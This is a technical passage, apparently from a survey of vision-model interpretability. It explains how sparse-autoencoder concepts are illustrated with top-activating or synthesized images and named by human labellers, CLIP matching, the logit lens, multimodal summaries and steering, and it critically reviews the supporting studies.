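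The last column of the table uses a compromise from Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), who set negative activations to zero before taking the mean in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They needed a score to guide an image generator and found this one more stable than the maximum alone. In the example it agrees with the maximum, and would with any number of tokens, because 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 is more than B's total.

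Bağcı and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking tokens instead of images. The same image can then appear several times, once for each region that strongly activates the unit.

### How many images to show

The number of top-activating images varies a lot between studies. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested how much this number matters, using computer-generated faces, microscope images of tissue, and satellite images. For each concept, GPT-4.1 wrote a description from example images. They scored the description by how well GPT-4.1 could use it to predict which new images activate the concept. Guessing would score about 50%.

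| Example images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 57.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| 8 | 59.3 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| 16 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| 24 | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.7 |

Most of the improvement from adding images comes from the first eight. For tissue, the difference between 8 and 24 images is less than 0.9 points, the smallest difference the researchers could reliably detect. With a single image, descriptions of face concepts were no better than guesses, presumably because one face has many traits and nothing indicates which one matters.

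Images that don't activate the concept can also help, since they let the explainer (the model that writes the description) rule things out. Adding randomly chosen ones raised the score from 62.0 to 65.9 for faces and from 67.3 to 69.6 for satellite images, but made little difference for tissue. Meissen and colleagues tested close lookalikes, which they found by weakening the concept in an image's vector and retrieving the real images with the nearest vectors. These lookalikes produced worse descriptions than no contrasting images at all. Real images that differ in just one concept are rare, so the lookalikes probably differed in other ways that misled the explainer.

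An image generator can produce closer pairs by changing only the concept. These pairs gave the best result for faces, 67.2, but did worse than random images for tissue and satellite pictures. A generator can remove glasses from a face, but it's unclear what should replace the water in a satellite picture of open water.

### Whole images, crops, masks and heatmaps

A whole image contains many things unrelated to the concept, so researchers often show where the concept is active. A mask hides every part of the image whose token doesn't activate the concept. A heatmap leaves the image visible and colours each position by its activation. A crop shows only a small piece of the image.

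Ferrando and colleagues compared descriptions made from masks with descriptions made from heatmaps. They generated pictures from each description and checked whether these activated the concept more than random photographs did. For Gemma 3, the pictures did so about 79% of the time with heatmaps and 72% with masks. For InternVL3, the two were nearly equal. Descriptions from masks were slightly better at identifying the active region. In Gemma 3, the average overlap between that region and the region that fitted the description was 0.21 for masks and 0.20 for heatmaps, where 1 would be a perfect match. These results don't clearly favour either method, but heatmaps were much more likely to lead to a background being described as an animal.

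Masks and heatmaps also treat each token as if it represented only its own square of the image, but attention moves information between tokens. The cause of an activation may therefore be elsewhere in the image, where a mask could hide it. Limpijankit and colleagues avoid this by using separate crops, so each activation can depend only on what is inside its crop. But the model then lacks the rest of the image, which it may need to recognize a patch of brown as a horse.

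### Real images and synthesized ones

Instead of searching a collection, researchers can synthesize images that activate a concept, as Olah and colleagues did for the neuron that responds to cats and cars. A common method repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the activation. Without restrictions it tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the concept strongly but shows nothing a person would recognize. The software therefore looks for the image x that maximizes

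s(x) − λR(x)

where s(x) is the activation, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural patterns and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Synthesized images can reveal a concept that is hard to see in real ones. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied the method to SAE units in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images. The top-activating images for one unit had no object or texture in common. The synthesized images showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the real images were composed along the same diagonal. Szokalski and Modrzejewski concluded that the unit responds to diagonal composition, which they say was not clear from the real images alone.

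The strongest synthesized image for this unit had an activation of 10.6, while the highest activation Szokalski and Modrzejewski observed in normal use was between 3 and 4. An image that far outside the normal range may not show what the unit usually responds to. The method also needed a suitable starting image and produced only noise without one. The researchers made the starting image by strengthening the same unit while the model generated a picture, so the result depends partly on that picture. In this case, the real images independently supported the interpretation.

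#### Sampling without a cut-off

Zhou and colleagues argue that selecting real images with an activation threshold distorts the sample, even though the images look natural. Suppose 90% of natural images have an activation of 0 for some concept, 9% have 1, and 1% have 2. If we keep every image with an activation of at least 1, nine-tenths of the sample will only just reach the threshold. If we raise the threshold to 2, we lose all of those images, and the concept may seem to mean something else.

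Their alternative is to include every image with a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is how common the image is in nature and β controls how strongly the sample favours high activations. If β is about 2.3, each additional unit of activation multiplies an image's weight by 10. The three groups in the example then have weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 1, so they make up 32%, 32% and 36% of the sample. Among all samples with the same average activation or a higher one, this one differs least from the distribution of natural images, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

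Nobody can list all natural images, so Zhou and colleagues approximate their distribution with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, they steer the image towards a higher activation of the unit. They tested the method on 100 SAE-like units from DINOv3, a vision model trained without text. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced which images.

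All four raters gave the new method a higher average than MACO, an existing method that optimizes a single image. But most of the difference came from one rater, who averaged 3.57 for the new method and 1.02 for MACO. The other three averaged 2.65 and 2.35. The raters didn't judge any real top-activating images, so the study doesn't show whether synthesized images are easier to understand than real ones.

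Generated images also depend on a collection, because the generator learned from one. With a generator trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. It seems best to use generated images alongside real ones, especially when the real ones have no obvious theme.

### Measuring how similar the images are

If a concept's top images are all alike, they are more likely to show a single idea. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduced the MonoSemanticity score to measure this similarity. The score uses all the probe images and gives more weight to those with higher activations, so nobody has to choose how many top images to include.

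To calculate the score for a unit, researchers first rescale its activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A separate vision model, usually DINOv2, then turns each image into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors measures how alike the images are. The score is the weighted average of these similarities:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here aₙ and aₘ are the rescaled activations of two different images, sₙₘ is the similarity between the images, and both sums cover all pairs. A pair has a large weight only if both images activate the unit strongly.

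Suppose four images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The similarity is 0.9 between the first and second images, 0.2 between the first and third, and 0.1 between the second and third. These pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and every pair that includes the fourth image has a weight of 0. The score is (0.72 + 0.10 + 0.04) / 1.7 ≈ 0.51.

An earlier version of the paper gave a formula that divides by the number of pairs, which would give 0.86 / 6 ≈ 0.14. With that formula, any unit that is inactive on most images would score close to 0, however similar its top images were. Some SAE units have a reported score of 1.00, so the reported scores almost certainly come from the weighted average in the published version.

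#### The user study

To check the score against human judgment, the researchers showed people two grids, each with one unit's 16 top-activating images, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The 71 participants answered 1,000 such questions in total. Three people answered each question, and the researchers took the majority answer.

People agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases, averaged over score differences from 0 to 0.9. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was 56.6%, barely better than chance. Agreement rose steadily as the difference grew and reached 100% for differences between 0.8 and 0.9, although that group contained only 63 questions.

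This is good evidence that the score measures how similar a set of images looks to people. But the question participants answered was almost the definition of the score, so the high agreement isn't very surprising. They didn't have to name the concept or predict which other images would activate it. Since untrained SAEs get similar scores, a high score can't show that an SAE has learned a concept from the model.

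#### Highest and average scores

The main results in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* compare the highest-scoring unit in each dictionary, which makes SAEs look more consistent than they are. In the last layer of CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best unit in a Matryoshka SAE with four times as many units as the layer has dimensions scored 0.89. The averages, given in the appendix, are 0.01 for the neurons and 0.23 for this SAE. With 64 times as many units as dimensions, the highest score rose to 1.00 but the average fell to 0.13.

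SAE units are still clearly more consistent than neurons on average, but a larger dictionary has more chances to contain a unit with an exceptionally high score. A unit that is active on only two probe images gets a score equal to the similarity between those images, so two near-duplicates are enough for a score close to 1.

Scores also depend on the model that compares the images. With CLIP instead of DINOv2, the neurons averaged 0.48 and the same SAE averaged 0.62, because CLIP gives even unrelated images fairly similar vectors. A score of 0.5 could therefore be impressive or ordinary, depending on the model. The score measures general similarity, which may have little to do with the concept. The diagonal-composition unit would probably score poorly because its images show such different things, even though one description fits them all.

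### Outliers among the strongest images

The images with the highest activations are sometimes poor examples of the concept. Meissen and colleagues describe a unit for hypochromasia, a paleness of stained tissue under the microscope, that may be most active on empty slides. Empty slides have very little stain, but they contain no tissue, and someone who saw only those images would name the concept "blank slide".

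To find out how common this kind of problem is, the researchers ranked all the images in which a concept was active, for each concept, and drew examples at random from above different percentile cutoffs. A cutoff at the 10th percentile included nearly all of these images, and one at the 90th included only the top tenth. They compared this with the standard method of using the images with the strongest activations. The scores again measure how well GPT-4.1 could predict activations from the descriptions.

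| Examples drawn from | Faces | Tissue | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 10th percentile | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Above the 40th | 61.2 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| Above the 50th | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Above the 80th | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Above the 90th | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Strongest images only | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

For tissue and satellite images, the standard method scored lowest. Its tissue score was 6.3 points below the best result. Guessing scores about 50, so the standard method lost nearly a third of the best result's improvement over guessing. For the faces, strong activations worked well, and using only the very strongest images lowered the score by less than one point. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the faces being computer-generated under controlled conditions, with few strange images.

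The researchers suggest two reasons for the drop on real data. The strongest images include more outliers, and they are less varied, so the explainer has less chance to identify what the concept's images have in common. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The researchers also tried selecting, from the strongest images, those most similar to each other, and this scored about the same as using the strongest images alone. That result doesn't rule out outliers as the explanation, because empty slides look very much alike and selecting for similarity could keep them.

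These results are a strong reason not to rely only on the top few images, at least for real data. Drawing some examples from the middle of the active range takes very little extra work.

### Backgrounds described as animals

A concept's top images often share something besides the concept. If a unit responds to thin branches and most of the probe images with branches also contain birds, its top images will contain birds too. Ferrando and colleagues call the resulting mistake contextual bias. In one of their examples, the description based on top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but the unit seemed to respond to the branches.

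They identified such cases by comparing these descriptions with ones from steering, in which they strengthened the concept inside the model while it processed a blank image and asked the model to describe the image. From each model they selected the 300 concepts whose two descriptions differed most in how well they fitted the active regions. They then counted how often the steering description described a background while the description from the top images described an animal.

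| Model | Masks | Heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 23 of 300 (7.7%) | 125 of 300 (41.7%) |
| InternVL3 | 19 of 300 (6.3%) | 125 of 300 (41.7%) |

(The paper gives 47.7% for Gemma 3 with heatmaps, but this doesn't match the count of 125.)

These percentages don't measure how common contextual bias is overall, because the researchers chose concepts on which the two methods disagreed. They also treated the steering descriptions as the reference, so the comparison can't show where steering was wrong. The difference between masks and heatmaps is more informative. A heatmap leaves the bird in view, where a mask would hide it, and relies on the explainer to focus on the coloured area. Current explainers evidently don't do this reliably.

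Adding many images of branches without birds to the probe set could also help, because they would probably appear among the top images and make the mistake less likely. Choosing such images in advance is hard for thousands of concepts, but it's practical for checking a few important ones.

### Meanings that change with activation strength

The top images may show only part of what a concept represents, even when they aren't outliers and their backgrounds aren't misleading. Zhou and colleagues synthesized images for one DINOv3 unit at increasing levels of activation. At low levels, the images showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a clear ball. At high levels, they consistently showed a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more.

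A person who looked only at the strongest images would call this a tennis-ball concept and might be surprised to find it active on an empty court. The unit may respond to tennis in general and most strongly to the ball. This is one example based on synthesized images, so it doesn't show how often meanings shift like this. A researcher can check any concept by looking at real images from several activation levels, such as the top 1%, the top 10% and the middle of the active range.

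### Units with several meanings

Some sets of top images have no common theme because the unit is polysemantic. SAEs reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Researchers can also sort the top images into groups and interpret each group separately.

Bağcı and colleagues sort the images by what caused the activation, because sorting them by appearance could split up a real concept whose images look different, such as diagonal composition. They assume that if a neuron responds to both dogs and violins, different neurons in the previous layer will activate it in the two cases. For every top-activating token, their method, DUNE, lists the contribution of each neuron in the previous layer, calculated as that neuron's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the neuron under study.

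Suppose a neuron receives input from three others, with connection weights of 2, 1 and 1. The contributions for three image tokens might be as follows.

| Token shows | Activations in previous layer | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3, 0, 1 | 6, 0, 1 | 7 |
| Violin | 0, 6, 1 | 0, 6, 1 | 7 |
| Another dog | 2.5, 0, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 6 |

The first dog and the violin activate the neuron equally, so the ranking doesn't separate them. But the cosine similarity between their contributions is only 0.03, compared with almost 1 for the two dogs. An algorithm that finds dense groups of similar lists of contributions would put the dogs in one group and the violin in another. PURE, an earlier method, also groups images by their contributions, but its algorithm requires the number of groups to be set in advance. DUNE's algorithm determines the number from the data and leaves ambiguous cases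 ungrouped.

Bağcı and colleagues then split the neuron into one part for each group. Each connection goes to the group that depends on it most, or to several groups if none clearly depends on it most. In the example, the dog part would have weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the violin part 0, 1 and 0.5. The first dog gives the dog part an activation of 6.5 and the violin part 0.5. These still add up to 7, so the rest of the network receives the same information. An SAE can't guarantee this, because its reconstructions contain errors.

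The grouping starts from the strongest activations, so it can miss a weaker meaning. If violins activate the neuron at most half as strongly as dogs do, a list of the top 100 tokens might contain only dogs. A longer list makes this less likely.

### How well people understand concepts from their images

These choices are meant to help people understand a concept, which can be tested. Earlier experiments often showed participants some images that strongly activate a unit and some that don't, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They replaced the top-activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain little information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another. Participants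 could apparently still rule out the wrong answer by looking at the images that don't activate the unit.

This flaw can change which model appears easier to understand. In an earlier study, the two models scored 83% and 80%. The new baselines measure what people could achieve without useful examples, and the first model scored only 23 points above its baseline, while the second scored about 26 points above.

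For their main study, Colin and colleagues used two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong option. Participants studied nine top-activating images of an SAE unit, with heatmaps, and one synthesized image. In one task, they clicked where they expected the unit to be active in a new image. In the other, they described the unit in words and rated their confidence. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

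The click score adjusts for some units being active over much larger areas than others. A click at a point with the average activation for the image scores 50. Suppose the average is higher than the activation at 80% of the points. A click at the 90th percentile then scores 75, because it is halfway in rank between the average and the maximum. A click at the 40th percentile scores 25, because it is halfway in rank between the minimum and the average.

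The researchers scored the descriptions for fit and agreement. Fit is the CLIP similarity between a description and crops of the unit's top-activating images, with a chance level of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same unit.

| Model | Click score | Fit | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
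| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

CLIP, SigLIP and the two DINO models are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. All four scored lower than ViT-B on the click test and both description measures. ViT-B is an older type of model of similar size that learned from labelled images, and ViT-S is a smaller version of it. People could still locate and describe many of the foundation models' concepts, and CLIP's click score was well above chance.

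The comparison may slightly favour the models trained with labels. The researchers trained the SAEs on ImageNet and selected units that were important for classifying its images, and a model trained to sort images into categories may have units that suit this task particularly well. The fit score is also a limited test of understanding, because a wrong description can still score well if it matches misleading top images. The click test is better in this respect because it uses new images.

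Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between how understandable a model's concepts were and how well it classified images, divided them into regions or grouped the parts of an object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but this is hard to establish with only six models. The correlation between fit and how well models divided images into regions was −0.77, which would be a strong negative relationship if it held for more models.

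Locality, or how concentrated a unit's activation is within an image, did correlate with all three measures. It is 1 if all the activation is at a single point and 0 if the activation is the same everywhere. In the example with 16 tokens, image A would score 1 and image B would score 0. Models with more local units had higher click scores (a correlation of 0.91), better-fitting descriptions (0.99) and more agreement (0.82). When the activation is diffuse, people have to guess which part of the image matters. This could be especially hard for concepts such as soft light, which may cover the whole picture and leave no particular place to click.

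People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had understood a concept. They were, on average, most confident about DINOv2's units (3.68 out of 5), but the model scored lowest on the click test and on agreement between descriptions.

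## How a concept gets its name

Several names usually fit the same set of top-activating images. If every image shows a border collie jumping for a frisbee, the concept could be dogs, border collies, jumping or frisbees. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this ambiguity as a main reason SAEs have been harder to apply to images than to text. The naming methods differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some use only the images, some use the concept's direction, and some change the concept's strength and observe the effect.

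### Labels written by people

The most direct method is to ask people what the images have in common. Limpijankit and colleagues did this with six art historians and 128 concepts from Qwen3's activations for artworks. A historian saw a concept's 24 top crops, each from a different work, and wrote up to three short labels. The labels were supposed to fit most of the crops, contain at most two ideas and make sense without the pictures. "Blue/green colors" was acceptable but "shared color palette" was not, because a reader wouldn't know which colours were meant. Three historians labelled each concept, for a total of 384 rounds of labelling.

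In *INSIGHT*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers instead. The workers saw five top images with the active regions marked and wrote a label of one or two words, or "NA" if they couldn't think of one. The study aimed for five answers to each of 1,000 questions, including 92 controls that showed unrelated images. At the study's rate of $0.10 per answer, labelling all 8,192 concepts in the INSIGHT dictionary would cost about $4,100. That is affordable for one dictionary, but the cost would add up when comparing many layers and training runs. Crowdworkers also can't replace experts for every subject, since far fewer people could identify Rococo drapery than a sailboat.

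People can say that a set of images has no common theme, which is an advantage over most automatic methods. But they see the same top images, so they will also mistake a concept for branches for one about birds if every branch has a bird on it. Colin and colleagues found that people can be confident about concepts they have misunderstood. Broad concepts may be especially hard to label. In the crowdworker study, people's labels matched the automatic names slightly less well for concepts that were active often. Wittenmayer and colleagues think this is because general concepts have more varied images and no obvious short name.

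### Matching against a fixed list

#### Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect

An early way to automate naming was to choose the best match from a list of concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used images in which people had marked the regions that show each of about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For every unit in a network, the software found the regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, then compared them with the regions marked for each concept.

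The measure was intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a unit's active regions cover 60 pixels, the regions marked "lamp" cover 80, and 40 pixels belong to both. The score is 40 / (60 + 80 − 40) = 0.4. Each unit got the label with the highest score, if that score was above 0.04. With such a low threshold, a unit could count as a lamp detector even if most of its active area was outside the lamps.

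Network Dissection could only return names that somebody had already marked in the images. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), by Oikarinen and Weng, removed this requirement by using CLIP to score how well each word in a list fits each probe image. A unit gets the word whose scores are high for the images that activate it. Suppose a unit has activations of 9, 0 and 8 on three images, CLIP's scores for "dog" are 0.28, 0.17 and 0.27, and its scores for "bus" are 0.15, 0.29 and 0.24. The scores for "dog" rise and fall with the activations, so the unit gets that name. Adding a candidate name only requires adding a word to the list, so Oikarinen and Weng could use the 20,000 most common English words. The method still fails if the right name isn't on the list or if CLIP can't recognize what it refers to.

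#### INSIGHT and related concepts

INSIGHT names a concept by comparing words with the concept's direction instead of with its images. It can do this because its concepts come from a version of CLIP whose image tokens share a space with CLIP's text vectors. It calculates the cosine similarity between the direction and the vector for each entry in a vocabulary, then picks the closest entry.

The vocabulary combines common English words, words and longer expressions that people have rated as fairly concrete, and frequent words and two-word phrases from image captions on the web. CLIP's text encoder is sensitive to grammar, and the usual templates, such as "a photo of a dog", favour nouns. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore wrote ten templates each for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and use whichever set fits the concept best.

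Simple matching works well for the broad concepts in INSIGHT's Matryoshka autoencoder but poorly for the specific ones, because the autoencoder's training is nested. The first group of units already reconstructs what all turtles have in common, so a later unit for leatherback turtles only has to add what distinguishes them from other turtles. The later unit's direction therefore represents only part of the concept, and the word closest to that direction may have nothing to do with turtles.

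To correct this, Wittenmayer and colleagues look for each concept's parents, which are more general concepts that are active in the same places. One concept is a parent of another if the image tokens it is active on account for at least 75% of the other's total activation. Suppose the leatherback concept is active on four tokens, with strengths of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the turtle concept is active on the first three. Those three account for 9/10 of the leatherback concept's activation, so "turtle" is a parent of "leatherback turtle". The reverse doesn't hold, because most turtle tokens don't show leatherbacks. Comparing tokens rather than whole images also avoids some false links, such as one between a field and a cow, which often appear in the same photograph but occupy different parts of it.

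The vector used to name concept i is then

b + 1.33 wᵢᵢdᵢ + Σ Dᵢₐwᵢₐdₐ

where the sum covers all the parents a. Here b is the SAE's constant vector, dᵢ and dₐ are the directions of the concept and its parent, and Dᵢₐ is the share just described. The weight wᵢₐ is the parent's average activation on the 30 tokens that activate concept i most strongly, and wᵢᵢ is the concept's own average on those tokens. The factor of 1.33, which the researchers found by trial, keeps the name specific.

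Suppose the space has two dimensions, the turtle direction is (1, 0) and the leatherback unit's direction is (0, 1). The vectors for the candidate names are (1, 0) for "turtle", (0.2, 0.98) for "leather" and (0.6, 0.8) for "leatherback turtle". Without the parent, the closest name is "leather", with a similarity of 0.98 against 0.8 for "leatherback turtle". Now suppose b is zero, both average activations are 1 and the share is 0.9. Adding the parent then gives (0.9, 1.33), which has a similarity of 0.92 with "leather" and almost 1 with "leatherback turtle", so the unit gets the correct name.

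The method still produces some poor names. In a group of concepts related to "sun lounger", the images for each concept were consistent and the links between concepts made sense, but several of the specific concepts got overly general names. Wittenmayer and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary may lack the right terms, or that CLIP's image and text vectors may not match closely enough for such fine distinctions. Feature absorption could also interfere with naming, because if a general unit switches off whenever a more specific one is active, the software won't find the link it needs to name the specific one.

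The names were significantly more similar to the crowdworkers' labels than randomly chosen names were, but this is a very easy test to pass. Naming a wheel rim concept "vehicle" would beat a random name, even though it misses what distinguishes the concept from its parent. The comparison also doesn't show how much the parents improve the names, since it didn't include names made without them.

### The logit lens

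A language model's output vocabulary can serve as a list of possible names for a concept. To choose the next token, the model multiplies its final internal vector by a matrix with one row per token, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most probable. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a concept's direction. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), a token with the row (1, 1) scores 1.4 and a token with the row (1, −1) scores −0.2, so the first token describes the concept better.

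Parekh and colleagues take the 15 highest-scoring tokens for each concept, then remove non-English words, very common words such as "the", and anything shorter than three letters, which leaves a short list of words. The calculation takes almost no time and needs neither probe images nor a second model. For the great majority of DePALM's concepts, the words fitted the top-activating images better than random words did. Both the words and the images for one of the "dog" concepts made it clear that the concept was about hot dogs.

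The lens needs a direction in the language model's own space, preferably from a late layer, where the words fit the images better. It can't be applied directly to CLIP's image encoder, which has no output vocabulary. It also returns single tokens, some of which are only pieces of words. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of a concept for strange, crowded scenes, which was active for an engraving that the model classified as Northern Renaissance. For this concept, the lens returned "weird", "frightening" and "mythical", but also "sat" and "weir", which is probably the beginning of "weird". These words suggest the mood but not how the artist made the picture. Dense crosshatching has no single-word name that is likely to come up, so the lens is less suited to naming styles.

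Even a name that fits both the words and the top images can be too narrow. Parekh and colleagues labelled 160 test photographs by hand for four of the dog concepts, then looked at those where a concept reached at least half its maximum activation. All the photographs for the hot dog concept showed hot dogs, and 93% of those for the black dog concept showed black dogs. The figure was 76% for brown or orange dogs and only 50% for bulldogs. The bulldog concept's top images already included toy dogs, so a careful reader could have noticed the problem. But the brown dog concept was sometimes active for dark dogs, and there was no sign of this in its words or top images.

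#### Borrowing names from text concepts

Kravets and colleagues also take names from the language model, but they get descriptions instead of single words. Other researchers have trained SAEs on the text activations of language models such as Gemma 2, and the website Neuronpedia lists descriptions of the SAEs' units. If an image token activates a text unit already labeled "dog", nobody needs to name a new visual concept.

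This doesn't work well in an ordinary vision-language model, because a text SAE may reconstruct image tokens badly. The method, VISTA, therefore retrains the connector between the image encoder and the language model. The training penalizes wrong answers, as usual, and also penalizes the text SAE's error in reconstructing the image tokens. After this training, the most active text concepts matched something visible in the image more than three times as often, on average.

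The names describe the retrained model, so they don't reveal how the original one represented the image. A name can also be attached to the wrong part of the image, such as "cat" on a patch of empty floor. With CLIP as the image encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, only 20% of the tokens that most strongly activated an object's concept were inside the box around that object. With DINOv2 as the encoder, 93% were.

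### Descriptions and summaries by a multimodal model

A more flexible approach is to have a vision-language model write the name. Limpijankit and colleagues first had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write a paragraph about each of a concept's 20 top-activating crops. They prompted it to describe the content and visual properties such as colour, texture, composition, light and the poses of any figures. They then gave it all 20 paragraphs and had it write one label for the dominant pattern.

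Ferrando and colleagues named concepts in one step, by showing the explainer the top five images together and asking for a single sentence. This lets the explainer compare the images directly. In the two-step version, it compares only the paragraphs it wrote about the images, so any detail they leave out can't appear in the label. The questions in the prompt also affect the label. If the explainer has to comment on the lighting in every crop, it may well mention lighting in the label even when the concept is unrelated to lighting.

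Limpijankit and colleagues also tested two ways of using CLIP to select a label. In both, GPT-5.2 read the same kind of paragraphs and proposed up to five labels. Plain selection chose the label with the highest average similarity to the concept's own 20 crops. Contrastive selection also penalized labels for similarity to crops from the five nearest concepts.

Contrastive selection can change the result when a label is true but too general. Suppose "dark oil painting" has a similarity of 0.30 to the concept's own crops and 0.29 to those of its neighbours, while "candlelit face" has similarities of 0.27 and 0.20. Plain selection would choose "dark oil painting". If contrastive selection subtracts the similarity to the neighbours' crops from the similarity to the concept's own, the differences are 0.01 and 0.07, and it would choose "candlelit face".

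#### A comparison on 128 art concepts

Limpijankit and colleagues compared these methods with the logit lens, using the art historians' labels as the reference. For each of the 128 concepts, they used GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, to compare the automatic labels in pairs on precision, recall and overall quality. A label loses precision when it adds things the historians didn't mention, and loses recall when it leaves out things they did.

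| Method | Precision win rate | Recall win rate | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of descriptions | 89% | 96% | 92% |
| Contrastive CLIP selection | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Plain CLIP selection | 44% | 35% | 39% |
| Logit lens | 13% | 26% | 21% |

Summaries clearly won, beating the other automatic label in 92% of comparisons. That figure doesn't measure how many summaries were correct. The four win rates in each column must average 50% because every method competes against the other three, so a method could win often even if all the labels were poor.

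The two CLIP methods started from the same kind of descriptions as the summaries, so their lower win rates suggest that CLIP is not very good at choosing between labels for art. Penalizing labels that also fit neighbouring concepts raised the win rate by about ten points, but it was still lower than that of the summaries.

The judge, GPT-5.4, is a weakness of the comparison because language models often prefer longer and more detailed answers, which would favour the summaries. It may also prefer text from its predecessor, GPT-5.2, but that can't explain why the summaries beat the CLIP methods, since GPT-5.2 wrote those labels too. Limpijankit and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend a larger study with human judges. The logit lens did so badly that a different judge would probably still rank it low, at least for art.

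#### Confident labels for unclear concepts

Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the success of summaries mostly to their detail. For concept 13, the historians wrote "hazy soft skies; loose impressionistic brushwork", while the summary mentioned a vague horizon, indistinct silhouettes, low contrast and muted tones that blend softly into each other. The summary is longer but describes much the same thing.

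Concept 53 shows how an automatic label can mislead. The historians found no theme connecting the crops and labelled the concept "no discernible correlation; human figures". The automatic label described dimly lit interiors with shadowed figures, often at tense moments, with strong backlighting and moody chiaroscuro (a marked contrast between light and dark). Some of the crops presumably did look like that, but someone who read only this label would think the concept was unusually well defined.

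An explainer asked for the dominant pattern will usually produce one, even when none exists. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore recommend relying on automatic labels only for coherent concepts. This is sensible but hard to do without human raters, because you can't tell from the label whether the concept is coherent. The historians rated about a quarter of the 128 concepts below the middle of the coherence scale, so concept 53 is unlikely to be a rare exception. Letting the explainer answer "no common theme", as the crowdworkers could with "NA", seems like an obvious thing to try.

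### Naming by steering

Top-activating images show what makes a concept active. Steering shows what the concept does to the rest of the model, which is different evidence about its meaning. Ferrando and colleagues give a vision-language model a plain white image and add the concept's direction to every image token in the middle of the encoder. Each token's vector h becomes

h + αd

where d is the direction that the SAE uses to reconstruct the concept and α sets the strength of the change. They chose α by testing it on 500 concepts. The language model then has to describe the "highlighted element" in one sentence, as if it were really in the image. Black images and random noise worked about as well as white ones.

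This method needs no probe images, so gaps in a collection can't distort the name, and it takes only one short run of the model per concept. Ferrando and colleagues applied it to the unit whose top images had produced the misleading description of a bird among blossoms, and got "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries". Steering also produced names for visual properties that don't belong to any particular object. For one unit in Gemma 3's encoder, the model described a blurred background that gives a sense of depth, and for another it described converging lines that recede into the distance.

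But a white image with an artificial signal added to it is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the language model may invent something to describe. Ferrando and colleagues checked what happens when they add no concept. The two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a blank white image, but the largest, with 27 billion parameters, described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". The main experiments used this largest version to name the Gemma 3 concepts, so a concept with little effect on the model might be called a bird even if it has nothing to do with birds. Names from random directions were much worse than names from real concepts, which shows that steering does convey information, though any single name could still be wrong.

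A name from steering may also differ from one based on images even when both are correct. The top images depend on the direction the SAE uses to detect the concept, while steering uses the direction that reconstructs it. If training hasn't aligned these directions well, the unit may respond to one thing and cause the model to describe something slightly different.

Ferrando and colleagues also combined the two methods by adding the concept's direction while the model processed the top-activating images. For the branch unit, this gave "Flowering tree branch", which keeps the blossoms but drops the bird. The combined names did better than those from either method alone on most measures, and the extra step takes almost no computation because the top images are already available. However, they still often described an animal when the concept seemed to be about the background. Ferrando and colleagues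 counted these mistakes among the 300 Gemma 3 concepts whose image-based and steering names differed most in how well they fitted the active regions. With heatmaps, the combined names made the mistake for 116 concepts, compared with 125 for names based on the images alone.

### Naming from reconstructed images

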